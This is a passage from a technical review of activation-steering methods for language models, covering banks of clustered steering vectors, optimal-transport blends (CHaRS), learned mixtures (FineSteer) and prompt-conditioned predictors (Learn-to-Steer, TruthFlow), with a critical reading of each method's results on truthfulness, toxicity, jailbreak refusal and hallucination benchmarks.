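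They then removed the matching step. For each activation, they found the nearest positive centre and the nearest negative centre separately, and subtracted the negative centre from the positive one to get the steering vector. With n clusters on each side, this allows n² vectors instead of n. In the four-centre example, the activation (3,1) is closest to the negative centre (4,0) and the positive centre (1,3), so its steering vector is (−3,3), which was not possible with matching. The nearest-cluster rule would have given (2,2).

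Removing the matching lowered the score on all six models, by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster rule, so restricting the choice helps. But the experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from pairing similar directions or just from having fewer vectors, because any one-to-one pairing would also have cut their number from n² to n. Comparing the matching with random pairings, or with pairings taken from the questions, would separate the two explanations.

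A further version let each head choose its own number of positive and negative clusters, using the silhouette score. For each point, this score compares a, the average distance to the other points in its cluster, with b, the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, and a point midway between two clusters scores about 0. The method averages the scores over all points and keeps the number of clusters with the highest average. The minimum was two, so every head got at least two clusters, even if its activations formed a single group.

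Choosing the counts automatically cost another 0.041 on average. The resulting scores are below ITI's on four models, equal on Mistral and higher only on Llama 2:

| Model | ITI | No matching | No matching, automatic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.509 | 0.661 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
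| Gemma 2 9B | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.403 |

A bank can therefore be worse than a single vector if the method has too much freedom in building it. Wang and colleagues describe the matching and the equal counts as regularisation, which means constraints that stop a method from fitting noise. The pull towards a single vector fits this description, and IDEEA may work partly because that pull keeps its vectors close to the mean.

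Trying several cluster counts takes little compute. Collecting the activations for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one GPU, and each count then needs less than half an hour of clustering and matching on a CPU. Reproducing all the results would take around 1,200 GPU-hours, mostly to generate and grade answers for each setting.

### Other behaviours

Wang and colleagues tried three more tasks, all on Llama 3 8B. One was the dictator game, in which the model chooses between two ways of dividing a payoff between itself and an anonymous partner. They steered it towards four traits: competitiveness, dislike of inequality, self-interest and concern for total welfare. Llama 3 itself wrote the training texts while playing characters with or without the trait. The score for each trait is a regression coefficient that measures how strongly the trait shows in the model's choices.

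| Method | Competitive | Dislikes inequality | Self-interested | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.557 | 0.086 |
| ITI | 0.404 | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.461 |
| CAA | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.880 | 0.387 |
| SEA | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.737 | 0.194 |
| IDEEA, least perpendicular | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.735 | 0.440 |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 0.445 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.527 |
| Prompt naming the trait | 0.578 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.468 |

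In a plain average of the four scores, the nearest-cluster rule gets 0.55, the least-perpendicular rule 0.54, and ITI and CAA 0.51 each. The standard errors on individual scores are around 0.03, and there was no held-out data for choosing the settings, so these differences are weak evidence for the bank. The nearest-cluster rule also has the highest average percentage gain of the steering methods, 292% against 269% for ITI, but percentages are misleading because two of the traits start near zero. A system prompt that names the trait averages 0.53, and a more detailed prompt that also explains how such a person decides averages 0.73.

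The political polarity task was to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones. Without steering, the model succeeded 12.0% of the time. CAA raised this to 45.6%, nearest-cluster to 46.2% and the least-perpendicular rule to 50.6%. The least-perpendicular score varied by about 8 points between test splits, so its lead over CAA is uncertain. ITI reached 36.6% and SEA only 12.4%.

In the toxicity test, vectors built from one dataset of safe and unsafe replies were used to steer the model on malicious prompts from another. The share of safe replies was 74.0% without steering, 79.1% with ITI, 78.9% with the least-perpendicular rule and 84.7% with nearest-cluster. The highest share, 91.7%, came from adding a single direction taken from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The same kind of steering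 lowered scores on TruthfulQA and had a success rate of only 0.2% on political polarity.

Wang and colleagues take the toxicity result as a sign that the clusters reflect the behaviour rather than quirks of the training data. The nearest-cluster score supports this, but the least-perpendicular rule, which chooses from the same kind of bank, does no better than ITI. Neither rule is consistently better across these tasks, so anyone using IDEEA would have to try both on held-out prompts.

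### Storing several vectors for each situation

IDEEA uses the same clusters to recognise an activation and to define the vectors. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) separate these two steps in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They aim to help a model solve maths problems in a few attempts when its attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes.

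They began with 200 problems and looked for points between reasoning steps where the model's next-token prediction was unusually uncertain. At each point, the model wrote 32 candidate next steps, and a language model judged which of them made progress. They then subtracted the average activation of the unhelpful steps from that of each helpful step to get a set of difference vectors. The candidates at each point all continue the same text, so the helpful and unhelpful steps don't have to be matched up afterwards.

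Zhang and colleagues then clustered the activations from just before the candidate steps to sort the situations into regions. Within each region, they clustered the difference vectors and stored each cluster's average. When the model becomes uncertain while solving a new problem, the method finds the nearest region, draws one of its vectors at random, and adds it until the end of that reasoning step. The draw is random so that different attempts take different approaches. The method steers only if the uncertainty is in the top fifth of the values measured on the calibration problems, and the strength increases with the uncertainty.

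On Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 83.4% to 86.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and from 70.0% to 83.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gain is four more problems solved. The method also beat four other ways of making attempts more varied, such as changing the prompt or the sampling temperature. None of these adds a steering vector, so the main comparison can't separate the benefit of the bank from the benefit of steering in general. However, Zhang and colleagues report that taking the model's current state into account is important, based on their ablations.

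## Blending several vectors from a bank

The nearest-cluster rule can change the steering vector abruptly. In the four-centre example, the bank holds (1,3) for activations near the negative centre (0,0) and (2,2) for those near (4,0), and the border between the two regions passes through (2,0). The rule picks (1,3) at (1.99,0) and (2,2) at (2.01,0), so activations only 0.02 apart get vectors 1.41 apart. Wang and colleagues repeat the choice at every token, so a tiny change in the activation can switch the vector partway through an answer.

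A blend avoids this jump by adding a weighted average of the stored vectors, with weights that change gradually with distance. At (2,0), both vectors get half the weight and the blend is (1.5,2.5). With the weights defined below, moving from (1.99,0) to (2.01,0) changes the blend by only about 0.007. However, an activation near a border gets a mixture that may suit neither cluster. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, they can cancel, as they can in a single average.

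Abdullaev and colleagues derive such a blend from optimal transport and call it Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering, or CHaRS.

### The difference of means as optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing some measure of the movement, here the average squared distance that a point travels. The source is the distribution of activations without the wanted behaviour, and the target is the distribution of activations with it.

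Suppose both clouds are Gaussian, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe their widths and tilts. The cheapest map is then

T(h) = m₂ + A(h − m₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

The matrix A reshapes the source cloud to match the target. In one dimension it is just the ratio of the two standard deviations, so if the target is twice as wide as the source, every point ends up twice as far from the mean. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map becomes

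T(h) = h + (m₂ − m₁)

This is difference-of-means steering with α = 1. Adding a single vector therefore turns one Gaussian distribution into another of the same shape with the smallest average movement of points.

Abdullaev and colleagues replace each Gaussian with a mixture of K Gaussians, one per cluster. Source cluster i has centre aᵢ and holds a share pᵢ of the source activations. Target cluster j has centre bⱼ and holds a share qⱼ of the target activations. The optimal transport map between two mixtures generally has no simple formula, so they allow only plans that combine moves from one Gaussian to another. The problem then reduces to finding the K × K table P with the lowest total transport cost, where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the data that moves from source cluster i to target cluster j. Row i must add up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ.

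Unlike IDEEA's one-to-one matching, this table can split a source cluster between several targets. The method then uses the average destination. It also averages over the source clusters, weighting each by the probability that the activation came from it:

T(h) = Σ p(i | h) (Pᵢⱼ / pᵢ) Tᵢⱼ(h), summed over all i and j

where Tᵢⱼ is the Gaussian map from cluster i to cluster j.

### The formula CHaRS uses

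This map would be hard to use directly because it requires each cluster's covariance matrix. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so each matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred texts. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore assume that matched clusters have the same covariance. Each Tᵢⱼ then becomes a shift by vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ, and Cᵢⱼ becomes the squared distance between the two centres. Letting each coordinate have its own variance didn't help, perhaps because they had too little data to estimate the variances well.

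K-means supplies the centres and cluster sizes. To fill in the table, they minimise

Σ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + λ Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The second term, the entropy regularisation, favours spreading each cluster over several targets, so a larger λ makes the spread more even. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this quickly. It starts with the table exp(−Cᵢⱼ/λ), then alternately rescales the rows and columns until both have the required sums.

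The last simplification replaces the probability p(i | h) with a weight based on distance:

k(h, aᵢ) = exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. CHaRS sets it separately for each activation, using the median squared distance to the source centres. The final steering rule is

h ← h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(h) (bⱼ − aᵢ)

wᵢⱼ(h) = Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ) / Σ Pₘₙ k(h, aₘ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all m and n.

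Abdullaev and colleagues say that using the table's row sums in place of the cluster sizes gives less weight to clusters that match poorly. But the constraints force each row sum to equal the cluster's size, so the two are identical once the algorithm has converged.

In the four-centre example, the activation (0.5,0.5) has squared distances of 0.5 and 12.5 to the negative centres (0,0) and (4,0), with a median of 6.5. Take σ² = 6.5, clusters of equal size and the same matching as before. The distance weights are 0.96 and 0.38, which become 0.72 and 0.28 after scaling to add up to 1. The blended vector is

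0.72 × (1,3) + 0.28 × (2,2) = (1.28, 2.72)

This lies between the vectors that IDEEA's two rules pick.

The result depends on the bandwidth, which the CHaRS paper and its code define differently. The paper sets σ, not σ², to the median squared distance, which would give nearly equal weights of 0.54 and 0.46. In *One Vector or Many?*, an independent test of CHaRS, Makarov (2026) points out that the released code divides each squared distance by the median. With a median of 6.5, that would give weights of 0.86 and 0.14.

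Without regularisation, transport finds the same matching as IDEEA here, because the squared distances in that matching sum to 18, compared with 58 for the alternative. With the regularisation strength λ set to the median squared distance, the code's default, only 81% of each source cluster goes to its match and 19% goes to the other target. The average shifts of the two clusters become about (1.97, 2.81) and (1.03, 2.19).

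However, transport favours short moves, which aren't always correct, so it doesn't fix the example in which IDEEA stored two copies of the single vector. The correct moves in that example were from (0,0) to (2,1) and from (2,0) to (0,1), with a total squared distance of 10. Moving both clusters straight up gives a total of only 2, so transport also produces (0,1) twice.

### How far a blend can depart from the mean

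Let ā and b̄ be the average source and target activations, so that v̄ = b̄ − ā is the difference of means. Every shift between clusters satisfies

vᵢⱼ − v̄ = (bⱼ − b̄) − (aᵢ − ā)

The K vectors aᵢ − ā add up to zero when weighted by cluster size, so they span at most K − 1 directions. The same holds for the target side, which gives at most 2K − 2 directions in total. With four clusters per side, the 16 shifts can differ from the mean along at most six directions. Abdullaev and colleagues use this in a variant called CHaRS-PCT, which keeps the mean and only the most important of these directions.

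The blended vector has even less freedom than this bound suggests. The activation affects only the weights of the source clusters, while the average shift Dᵢ of each cluster stays fixed. Makarov proves that these shifts, weighted by cluster size, always average to v̄, whatever the matching. In the example, (1,3) and (2,2) average to (1.5,2.5), and so do the blurred shifts (1.97,2.81) and (1.03,2.19). If wᵢ is the total weight on source cluster i, then

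blended vector − v̄ = Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ) Dᵢ

The blend can therefore vary along at most K − 1 directions. In the example, every blend lies on the line between the two cluster shifts. The formula also shows that a blend is close to the ordinary single vector if its weights stay close to the cluster sizes, so comparing the weights with the sizes is a simple way to check whether the blend adds anything.

### Toxicity

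Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on reducing toxic text. They steered the layers in order, fitting each layer's clusters after steering the earlier layers. The steered models then continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations, and the researchers used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales each coordinate of the activation separately. To measure side effects, they computed the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

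| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS produced less toxic text on all three models, and a second language model acting as judge gave the same ranking. The difference on Gemma is about as large as the variation between runs. CHaRS has 2% to 6% higher perplexity than Linear-AcT and scores 0.2 to 1.1 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that it doesn't reduce general ability by comparison. Its lower toxicity may simply be the result of stronger steering.

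A larger problem is that Linear-AcT isn't a single vector, since its rescaling makes the change depend on the activation. Makarov ran the missing comparison, using the released CHaRS code and 3,000 prompts to test CHaRS against a baseline that adds the difference of means at every layer. On both Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, at two steering strengths, the methods were statistically equivalent, to within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

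This is because the blend hardly varied. The toxicity code clusters the average activations of whole texts, with four clusters per side. These averages lie close together and far from any individual token, so a token is almost equally distant from all four. For a typical token, the largest distance weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average steering vector came within 3% of the difference of means. When Makarov steered only one layer at strength 2, the two methods produced identical text for about half the prompts.

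This doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere. Makarov didn't test the two larger models, on which CHaRS had its biggest advantage over Linear-AcT, and other tasks use different activations. Abdullaev and colleagues varied the number of clusters only in experiments on overriding refusals. In those experiments, CHaRS generally beat a single vector, but adding clusters didn't steadily improve the results.

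Makarov then built a version that could differ more from a single vector. It clusters individual tokens, uses 32 clusters per side, keeps the matching sharp and cuts the bandwidth to a tenth of the default. Among the nearer half of the clusters, the default bandwidth can raise one's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 2.7, while the narrower one allows a factor of about 22,000. A token's largest cluster weight still averaged only about a third, so each token received a blend of several vectors.

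The table shows how much lower toxicity was with each version than with the difference of means, when all were applied to one layer at strength 3.

| Version | Gemma 2 2B | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 clusters, narrow bandwidth | 39% less | 61% less |
| 4 clusters, narrow bandwidth | 31% less | 18% less |
| 32 clusters, nearly constant vector | 30% less | 29% less |

The 32-cluster version also produced more fluent text than a difference of means strong enough to remove as much toxicity, with perplexity 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the reduction on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma. No prompts were held out, so the choice of settings may have inflated the results somewhat.

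The last row makes it harder to attribute the gain to input-specific steering. This version uses the same clusters and matching, but it ignores cluster sizes and uses a very wide bandwidth, so every token gets almost the same vector. It still beats the difference of means, because its vector is slightly longer and points in a slightly different direction. On Gemma, the version that varies by token left about as much toxicity as this nearly constant one, so much of the benefit there could come from finding a better single vector. On Granite, the version that varies by token did clearly better, although the two versions differ in more than one setting.

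The clusters also don't correspond neatly to kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Most of the largest clusters contain function words and other common words, while those with the longest shifts contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. Toxic words got only 1% to 6% more push along the difference of means than they would from the single vector, while function words and punctuation got 11% to 17% less.

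Blurring the matching with the code's default λ made the narrow-bandwidth version's text collapse into repeated fragments at strength 3. The four-centre example suggests why. A completely blurred matching sends both negative centres to (3.5,2.5), the average of the positive centres, so their shifts are (3.5,2.5) and (−0.5,2.5). These still average to (1.5,2.5), but with a narrow bandwidth each activation gets mostly its own cluster's shift. Activations from different clusters therefore end up close together, which may erase information the model needs. Makarov offers a similar explanation but didn't test it.

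### Image style

CHaRS can also steer image generators. Abdullaev and colleagues tried to steer FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, toward a cyberpunk or sketch style. They used 512 image captions as the source prompts and added style tags such as "neon_lights" to make the target prompts. They then steered the model on 60 new captions at several strengths.

For cyberpunk, CHaRS produced the style at lower strengths than Linear-AcT, and its images matched the original captions more closely, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In one example, though, the horses in the caption became cars. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport.

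They also showed 44 people pairs of images from the two methods. Participants preferred CHaRS's style in 78.9% of comparisons for sketches, but only 54.3% for cyberpunk, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. They preferred how CHaRS matched the caption in 63.1% of comparisons for sketches and 59.8% for cyberpunk. CHaRS looks better than Linear-AcT, especially for sketches, but this experiment has no single-vector baseline either.

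### Learning the weights

CHaRS computes its weights from distances, which works poorly if nearby prompts need different vectors. In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to choose the weights. They call the method a mixture of steering experts, after language models that split computation among many subnetworks called experts, but each expert in *FineSteer* is a stored vector.

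To build the bank, they compute a difference vector δ from the preferred and undesired answers to each question. They scale these vectors to length 1 and cluster them with K-means. They choose the number of clusters using a score that compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The cluster centres c₁, …, c_K form the bank and stay fixed during training.

The weights come from attention, the same kind of calculation that transformers use to pass information between tokens:

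wⱼ(h) = softmax((M₁cⱼ) · (M₂h) / √d)

Here h is the activation for the prompt, and M₁ and M₂ are trained matrices that map the stored vectors and the prompt into a shared space with d dimensions. A larger dot product means a better match. The softmax turns the K scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A blend of a few centres can't reproduce every difference vector, so the method adds a learned correction:

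v(h) = Σ wⱼ(h) cⱼ + B r(h)

The columns of B are the 10 to 15 main directions along which the training differences vary, and r is a small network that predicts how far to move along each one. The correction may account for much of the steering vector. If the centres keep the scale of the length-1 vectors, no blend of them can be longer than 1, so the correction would have to supply the rest of any longer difference.

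Training minimises

L = (1/M) Σ ‖v(hᵢ) − δᵢ‖² + λ‖Θ‖²

where M is the number of training examples and Θ contains the trained parameters. The second term keeps these parameters small, and its λ is unrelated to the one in CHaRS. The first term is the same squared error that the difference of means minimises among fixed vectors. The network has to predict, from the prompt alone, the difference that the two answers would produce.

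The method reads the prompt once and adds the resulting vector at every token, whereas CHaRS computes a new blend for each token. FineSteer also has a gate that mostly leaves ordinary requests unsteered.

### Truthfulness and jailbreak defence

Weng and colleagues trained FineSteer on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 409. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was closer to the known correct answers or the incorrect ones. One baseline was BiPO, which trains a single vector to make preferred answers more likely and undesired answers less likely.

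| Model | Unsteered | ITI | BiPO | FineSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.08% | 45.97% | 47.95% | 54.79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.48% | 50.37% | 48.90% | 62.35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.41% | 47.92% | 47.92% | 54.28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.92% | 61.37% | 62.59% | 70.90% |

FineSteer had the highest truthfulness score on all four models. The score doesn't measure whether answers are informative, so evasive answers could account for part of the gain. TruthFlow, which predicts a vector from the prompt without a bank, came second on every model. This suggests that adapting to the prompt helps even without stored vectors.

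The most direct test replaced the whole mixture with the average difference vector on Qwen 2.5 7B. Truthfulness fell from 54.28% to 50.86%, a difference of 14 questions out of 409. The single vector alone achieved about two-fifths of the mixture's improvement over the unsteered model. The test removed the bank and the learned correction together, so it can't separate their contributions. Weng and colleagues don't say whether they chose a new steering strength for the single vector, which could matter because FineSteer worked reliably on Qwen only at strengths between 2 and 3.

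The results differ for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Weng and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, disguised each with seven attack methods, and measured how often the model refused.

| Model | Unsteered | BiPO | FineSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.43% | 99.00% | 98.14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.57% | 99.71% | 99.28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.71% | 98.00% | 98.85% |

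BiPO's single vector did slightly better than FineSteer on Llama and Qwen and slightly worse on Gemma, with no gap larger than six of the 700 prompts. A model that refused everything would also score well on this measure, and BiPO did refuse many harmless requests, which FineSteer's gate largely avoids. But a single vector was enough to produce the refusals.

Weng and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of directions each task needs. A model can give the same refusal to almost any harmful request, so one direction can work for all of them. Mistakes on TruthfulQA have different causes, and correcting them may require different changes. Their plot of the TruthfulQA difference vectors shows several groups, which fits this explanation, but they don't check whether the groups correspond to different kinds of mistake.

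The jailbreak results also show that a behaviour may not need several vectors even if its difference-of-means vector works poorly. On one attack, which rewrites harmful requests as tasks such as completing code, Qwen refused 88% of the time with the difference-of-means vector and 97% with FineSteer's mixture. BiPO's single vector reached 100%, so a better vector removed the need for a bank. FineSteer also reached 100% in the main experiment, so its score varied between runs.

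Training a single vector with BiPO didn't have the same effect on TruthfulQA. It scored 47.92% on Qwen, below both the average difference vector and the unsteered model. This makes truthfulness the stronger case for input-specific vectors, although BiPO may just have been poorly suited to the task. A more convincing comparison would train a bank and a single vector with the same objective and tune both equally.

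## Training a small network to predict the vector from the prompt

FineSteer trains a network to weight the vectors in a bank. A simpler design drops the bank and trains the network to output the steering vector directly. Learn-to-Steer, a method by Parekh and colleagues, does this for models that take images as well as text.

### Making a target for each prompt

The network needs examples of the vectors it should produce. For each training prompt, Parekh and colleagues choose a good and a bad completion to suit that prompt. If the prompt asks how to hack a bank account, the good completion treats the request as harmful and the bad one treats it as safe. If it asks for financial advice, the good completion says that a financial expert should answer it. They append each completion to the prompt, run both texts through the model and subtract the activations at the last token:

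z = h(prompt + good completion) − h(prompt + bad completion)

This is an ordinary difference vector, except that the completions vary with the prompt. Adding z while the model answers the same prompt steers it effectively, but computing z for a new prompt requires knowing which behaviour the prompt calls for. In the hallucination experiment below, the good completion contains the correct answer, so anyone who could compute z would not need to steer. z is therefore an oracle vector, which can serve as a training target and as a reference point for the predictions.

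The network's only input is h, the activation at the prompt's last token. It has two layers:

g(h) = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the model in the main experiments, an activation has 4,096 numbers. The network's first layer reduces these to 100, tanh maps each to between −1 and 1, and the second layer expands them back to 4,096. Every predicted vector is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of 100 learned directions, which makes the network fairly similar to a blended bank. Parekh and colleagues initialise these directions by decomposing the training targets, which made training more stable.

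Training minimises the squared error

E‖z − g(h)‖²

They also add absolute-error and cosine-similarity terms, which helped slightly. Once they have saved the activations, training no longer uses the language model, so on one GPU it takes 10 to 20 seconds for safety and about a minute for hallucinations.

For safety, the network reads the prompt at layer 30 and the method adds the vector at layer 15. For hallucinations, both happen at layer 14. The network can read a later layer than the one being steered because the model processes the whole prompt before it starts writing, and the method steers only the answer. To choose the safety steering layer, Parekh and colleagues steered 200 training prompts with vectors from the refusal completions and counted answers containing words such as "dangerous". This way, they didn't have to train a network for each candidate layer.

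### Uncertain predictions

Squared error rewards a compromise when the prompt doesn't settle which vector is right. In the earlier example, some prompts need (2,1) and others need (−2,1). Suppose that, among prompts with a given activation, a share q needs the first vector. The squared error is then smallest at the average:

q(2,1) + (1 − q)(−2,1) = (4q − 2, 1)

If q is 0.5, the best prediction is (0,1), which is the single vector. If q is 0.8, it is (1.2,1), and the network outputs the full (2,1) only when q is 1. In general, the less information the activation carries about the target, the closer the predictions are to the difference of means.

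This can be an advantage, because the push is weaker when its direction is in doubt. It also removes noise, because each target contains accidental features of its prompt and completions, which the network can't predict and so averages out. But if the choice is between a refusal and a referral to an expert, the average may produce neither, and raising α makes the vector longer without changing the mixture. The absolute-error term may help, since on its own it would favour the more common value of each coordinate, giving (2,1) when q is 0.8.

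### Safety

The safety experiment used 1,531 prompts from MM-SafetyBench. Each prompt pairs harmless text with an image. A phrase at the bottom of the image names an activity, and the text is a request for steps to carry it out. Nine of the twelve scenarios concern harmful or illegal activities. The other three cover legal, financial and health questions, where the model should refer the user to a human expert. Parekh and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

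They compared the predictor with three baselines. The first is a single vector, the average of all the targets. The second is also a single vector, but computed using the refusal completions for every prompt, including the requests for advice. The third is a random vector of the same length as the targets. For each method, they used the strength that worked best while keeping the average response quality within 10% of the unsteered model's. Another model graded quality from 0 to 9.

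A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 up. For advice questions, the deferral score is the share of answers that contain a phrase such as "consult a" or "seek legal advice".

| Method | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Expert deferral | Quality |
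|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Single vector, average of all targets | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Single vector, refusal completions only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Learn-to-Steer | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| Oracle | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

Learn-to-Steer reduces unsafe answers only slightly more than the refusal vector does, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.75). There was little room for improvement because all nine harmful scenarios share the same completions and call for the same response, so one vector can work for all of them. The random direction achieves nearly half of Learn-to-Steer's reduction, presumably because any large enough disturbance makes the model worse at giving instructions.

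The targets also point in unusually similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to their mean. If they are all about the same length, the mean alone removes 0.73², or 53%, of the squared distance, compared with at most a quarter for the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis. As with Braun's instruction prompts, much of this similarity probably comes from reusing the same added text.

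Expert deferral is a better test, since it requires a different response from refusal. The refusal vector hardly increases deferral, and it often makes the model treat harmless questions about money or health as dangerous. With Learn-to-Steer, the model gives more neutral answers and defers more often. The deferral scores are all multiples of 1/76, so they seem to cover only 76 test prompts. The model deferred on 30 of them with Learn-to-Steer, 21 with the refusal vector and 25 with the average of all targets. Parekh and colleagues call the refusal vector significantly worse at deferral but report no significance test. Comparing 30 with 21 as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.12, although a test that compared the answers prompt by prompt might be more sensitive.

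Even if the gain is real, it may not require a network that outputs vectors. The experiment has only three kinds of completion: harmful activities, legal and financial questions, and health. Targets are very similar within each kind but not across kinds. A classifier that picked one of three stored vectors might therefore do just as well, but Parekh and colleagues didn't try this.

The predictor scores slightly better on both measures than the oracle it was trained to match. This is possible because a difference between two completions isn't necessarily the best vector to add, and the network may improve on it by averaging out noise. However, chance could explain both gaps, since the gap in unsafe answers isn't significant (p = 0.45) and the gap in deferral is a single prompt.

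Learn-to-Steer also has failures that don't show up in the averages. In one example, the answer was safe but had nothing to do with the image. In another, the model briefly discussed how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, then advised against it.

### Hallucinated objects

The second experiment used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of them. POPE has three subsets of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how its creators chose the absent objects. The good completion starts with the correct answer and the bad one with the wrong answer, and the model writes the rest of each. For a picture of a skier, the good completion says that there is no couch and describes the skier, while the bad one describes a couch in the snow. Here the target is the difference between the two completions' activations, each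 averaged over all the completion's tokens.

The table gives the accuracy on each subset.

| POPE subset | Unsteered | Random direction | Single vector | Learn-to-Steer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.877 | 0.899 |
| Popular | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| Adversarial | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.834 |

The single vector lowers accuracy on all three subsets. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects in the completions, which makes the targets too different for their average to be useful. The balance between yes and no answers is probably just as important. The target points from "no" towards "yes" when the object is present, and the other way when it is absent. With equal numbers of each, these parts cancel and the average contains almost no information about which answer to give.

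Learn-to-Steer improves accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. It achieves 62% of the oracle's gain on the random subset, 44% on the popular one and 34% on the adversarial one, where the absent objects are the easiest to imagine in the picture. A possible explanation is that the prompt's activation gives weaker evidence about these objects, in which case squared-error training would produce weaker steering. Even the oracle, which uses the correct answer, gets 10% to 17% of questions wrong, so a better network alone wouldn't eliminate the mistakes.

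These results are less clear evidence for changing the vector's direction than they first appear. Let u be the direction from "no" to "yes". If the targets are mostly u or −u, and q is the probability that the object is present, the best prediction is

qu + (1 − q)(−u) = (2q − 1)u

This is a single direction whose strength depends on the input and can be negative. The network would then act as a classifier that detects the object, and steering would make the answer reflect the result. Training such a classifier on the same activations, and using it only to set the sign and strength of one vector, would test whether the rest of the predicted vector matters.

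The same images may also appear in both the training and test data. Each subset has 500 images with six questions per image. Parekh and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, but don't say whether they kept each image's questions together. If they split the questions at random, about 99.8% of test questions would have at least one other question about the same image in the training set (1 − 0.3⁵). The network could then learn something about an image from one question and use it on another. Splitting by image, as Liu and colleagues split by patient, would prevent this.

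The F1 scores, which normally combine precision and recall, add no information beyond the accuracy. All but one equal 2a/(1 + a), up to rounding, where a is the accuracy. F1 takes this value when every label is positive, so the scores can't show whether steering made the model say yes too often.

A test on image captions gives some evidence that the network learned more than how to answer the POPE questions. On 500 images, the two measures of invented objects fell from 52.8% to 51.8% and from 17.3% to 16.1%. Both drops are small, but another model rated the steered captions better 64% of the time. The test had no single-vector baseline. On their project page, Parekh and colleagues describe the method as reducing hallucinations "to some extent", which seems right.

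### TruthFlow

*TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to truthfulness in text-only models, but with a different kind of network. For each training question, the target d is the average activation over the tokens of a correct answer minus the average over the tokens of an incorrect answer. The network predicts d from h, the activation at the question's last token.

It does this by flow matching, a technique that some image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. Instead of predicting d in one step, the network learns how to move gradually from h to d. During training, it receives a random time t between 0 and 1 and the point

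z_t = (1 − t)h + td

which lies on the straight line between them. It learns to output the velocity along that line, d − h, by minimising

E‖(d − h) − f(t, z_t)‖²

For example, if h is (3,1) and d is (1,2), the velocity is (−2,1) along the whole path. For a new question, the method starts at h and follows the predicted velocities in 16 steps until t = 1. The endpoint is the correction, which the method adds to every token of the question and answer at one layer. The intermediate points never enter the language model.

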